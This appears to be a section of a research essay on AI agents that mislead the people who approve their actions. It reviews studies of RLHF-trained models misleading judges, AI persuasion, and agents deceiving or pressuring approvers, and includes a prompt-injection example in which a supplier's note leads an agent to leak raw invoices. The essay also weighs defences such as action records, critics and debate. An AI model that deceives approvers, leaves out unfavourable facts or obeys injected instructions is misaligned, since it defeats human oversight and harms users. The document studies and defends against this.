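An agent may deceive the approver. It might tell Marta that the candidate has agreed to Tuesday when nobody has asked him. She can't catch this by reading the proposal carefully, because nothing in it looks wrong. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use simulated applications, tests for this by comparing what an agent reports to its user with a time-ordered record of what it saw and did. It distinguishes misleading reports from honest reports of failure.

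An agent can also argue for one side by leaving out facts that favor the other. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. Marta could check each statement in the proposal, find it correct, and still not notice that something was missing.

Training can produce convincing proposals even if nobody intends to mislead. Suppose Marta's assistant makes 1,000 proposals, 100 of them bad. She approves all the good ones and catches 60 of the bad ones, so she approves 940. If the assistant learns to avoid half of its mistakes, it makes only 50 bad proposals. She catches 30 of them and approves 970 proposals in total. If it instead learns to make its bad proposals look better, and she catches only 20 of the 100, she approves 980. Training that rewards approval would favour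 the more convincing assistant, although it carries out 80 bad actions and the more accurate one only 20.

A developer who never trains on approvals can get a similar result by testing several versions of an assistant and keeping the one whose proposals users accept most often. In either case, Marta may read as carefully as before, but the assistant makes fewer of the mistakes she would notice.

### Training on human approval

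*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, produces models that mislead people in practice. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the original model to earn high predicted ratings.

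In one task, a model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote programs. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge the models' answers to 250 questions in each task, from before and after training. For the reading task, they hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. People earned more for correct judgments.

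Wen and colleagues trained the reading model with two reward models, one built from ratings of similar answers and the other from general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings to build a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests, which resembled what their judges usually checked.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Rise in approval of all answers |
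|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training. Judges caught about 52 per cent of wrong programs, down from about 70 per cent before training. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers they caught fell by about 24 percentage points with either reward model.

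Inattention doesn't explain these changes. The judges used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests for them, but the wrong programs often passed those tests. The reading passages were several thousand words long, more than most people can read in three minutes, so judges with more time might have done better.

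Later work casts doubt on some of this evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that, in 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the model didn't have enough text to work out the right answer. The reward models were never given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

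Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. They then cut the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, but unlike in the original experiment, the model didn't gain reward while becoming less accurate. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on other details of the set-up too. They didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they don't know how convincing people would have found the newer model's wrong answers.

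Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because people who judge a model's answers often have limited information too. Their paper doesn't mention this choice, but the limit makes the experiment more relevant to approval gates, where an approver often sees an agent's argument without the material behind it, as the reward models did. The experiment is weak evidence about how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people, but it suggests what may happen when a model can't find the right answer and is rewarded by a judge that can't check its work.

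Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from their users.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI systems are when told to persuade. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers didn't tell participants which kind of persuader they had.

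The AI systems shifted opinions more than every group of human persuaders did. They beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, top performers in a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

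In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, a chat with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a chat with a professional canvasser by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to come mainly from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's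 claims that were false.

This casts doubt on the teaching in Schulman's proposal. Participants who talked to the AI felt they had learned a lot, and inaccurate claims contributed to that feeling as much as accurate ones did. Prior knowledge reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders only a little, from 7.0 points with people who knew less about the issue to 5.4 with people who knew more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline does little to protect people who approve an agent's actions, because they only have to stay persuaded until the agent acts.

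Marta's position also differs from that of the participants, who were discussing national policy with a stranger instructed to change their minds. She knows what she wants from her Friday, so an assistant would probably find it harder to persuade her that she wants the interview moved than to persuade her that the candidate doesn't mind. A developer could also limit how much an agent writes in support of a proposal. That might remove some of the advantage of volume, but a short proposal can omit the train ticket just as easily.

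### Experiments closer to approval

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a job, to do with the help of an agent that the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6 per cent noticed the deception, and 2.7 per cent correctly identified it. Technical experts did worse than other participants in some tasks. Participants who were sceptical to begin with did better.

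Security warnings often made participants trust the agent more, perhaps because a system that warns its users seems honest. Li and colleagues found that warnings work only if they interrupt the task and make checking easy. More than 90 per cent of the participants who perceived a risk said the experience had made them more cautious, but the study relied on self-reports for this. It also measured whether people noticed the deception while using an agent, not whether they would have refused a proposed action.

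Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, studied approval itself, but with AI models as the approvers. One model asked another to approve a request that broke a written policy, for example on data protection or code security. The approving model had the policy and usually refused. Smith and colleagues then instructed the proposing model to use one form of influence, and measured how much the approval rate rose across three settings:

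- persuasion, with arguments but no lies or threats: 19 points
- deception, with false information: 31 points
- coercion, with threats: 6 points

AI approvers don't get tired, and these had the rules in front of them, so the results show that attention and a clear policy aren't enough. But part of the rise may come from extra chances, because a proposing model told to influence the approver could try again after a refusal, sending up to four messages, while the other runs ended at the first decision. The experiment also measured what models can do when told to influence an approver, not how often they would do it on their own.

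A simple defence against repeated attempts could be to limit how often an agent can resubmit a rejected proposal and to show the approver when a proposal is a resubmission. If Marta has already refused to move the interview, a new argument for moving it should appear beside her earlier refusal.

None of these studies measured whether an agent can persuade a human approver to allow a bad action, so the evidence for it is only indirect. A direct test would plant bad actions among an agent's proposals and randomly assign approvers to see either the agent's own argument or a neutral description of the same action. The difference in how often the two groups catch the bad actions would show how much the argument matters.

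### Facts from the record

A designer can reduce the agent's influence by taking the facts on the approval screen from a record of the agent's actions instead of from the agent's summary. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested this with people who approved or refused an agent's actions (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026).

In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. Nothing in the request shows that sending the file would break the user's rule.

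Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Catch rate | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action added | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
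| User's original rule and a full log of events added | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the last version, the volunteer would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. This statement was linked to the events that supported it, but the volunteer still had to decide whether sending the attachment broke the rule. Comprehension scores rose from 57 per cent with the short description to 82 per cent with this version. Software could use the same record to set Schulman's quiz, for instance by asking what the attachment contains, so that the agent would not control the questions or the answers.

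Under the values assumed earlier for Marta's interview, the gain from asking rises from about 1.5 with the short description to 2.5 with the most detailed screen. These figures don't account for the approver's time, which doubled.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with only 20 people per group, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. The agent didn't argue for its requests, so the study doesn't show whether people would still rely on the facts if an agent offered a persuasive reason to ignore them.

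The software also has to find the right facts. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89 per cent of 120 violations in a separate test without human approvers. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent completed fell from 43 to 5 per cent. When a violation depended on a chain of several files, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the two fullest screens.

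Records can also be hard to interpret, as were the unexplained commands in the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found in three studies that people overlooked errors in long lists of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made people more confident, especially when they were wrong.

The record works best against deception, because it can contradict a false report, and is less reliable against one-sided advocacy. A log of the assistant's actions might show that it opened the candidate's email, but Marta would learn about the ticket only if the software displayed the email or picked out the relevant sentence. A program that picks out sentences has to judge what matters to her, so it can leave out the same thing the assistant did.

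### Critics, second models and debate

A second AI model can decide whether to allow an action, or it can act as a critic that alerts the approver to possible problems. A critic could alert Marta to the ticket and leave the decision to her. To do this, the critic needs the candidate's email, not just the assistant's summary.

Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than people did, and Smith and colleagues' results support withholding the agent's explanations from it. But a model can also reject what it should approve. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave AI overseers correct recommendations with varying accounts of the steps behind them. The odds of rejection were 2.82 times as high with a detailed account as with no account. An overseer that wrongly rejected 10 per cent of correct recommendations with no account would therefore reject about 24 per cent with a detailed one.

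One of these overseers, Qwen3-Next-80B, was just as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it correctly accepted one. Software therefore couldn't use its confidence to pick out its false alarms. Other overseers were noticeably less confident when they were wrong, so a designer could send their low-confidence rejections to a person.

If a developer rewards a critic whenever Marta accepts an objection, the critic too may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Asking it to quote the email or record behind each objection would let her check the objection, and software could confirm that the quotation is real. She would still have to judge whether the quotation mattered.

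In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. This could help with one-sided advocacy, since the model arguing against moving the interview has a reason to mention the ticket. A 2024 paper by Khan and colleagues supports the idea, and its title gives the main result, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges answered questions about a story they hadn't read in full, but Chandna and colleagues note that they had other information to help them.

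Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of critics, debate and similar aids hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind an approver most needs help with. Debate also depends on at least one side knowing the relevant fact, and two copies of the same model may both miss it. People in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments hardly noticed false claims, so adding a second debater's claims could confuse a judge who can't check either side.

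Debate also takes time. A company might reasonably read two opposing cases before deciding whether to let an agent sign a large contract, but Marta wouldn't want to read them for every calendar change. For many of her decisions, the right answer is also just the one she prefers.

### Taking approval out of the reward

Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people much less often than the models trained to win approval. This supports removing the reward for approval, though the reading-task comparison has the same problem of shortened passages.

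The remedy needs some other way to tell good proposals from bad ones. Wen and colleagues could use questions with known answers and programs with existing tests, but nothing comparable exists for Marta's Friday. A developer could have people review a small random sample of proposals, with the full record and as much time as they need, and train only on their verdicts. Such reviews are expensive, and reviewers still can't know everything Marta wants. MONA isn't a substitute, because it still rewards a single proposal for being convincing.

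A developer may reward an agent only for finishing tasks, not for getting approval. But if the agent can't finish without permission, training still favours proposals that people approve. To remove that pressure, the developer would have to give a sound proposal the same reward whether or not the user accepted it, and reward the agent for pointing out a good reason to refuse. Marta's assistant would then lose no reward by telling her about the train ticket.
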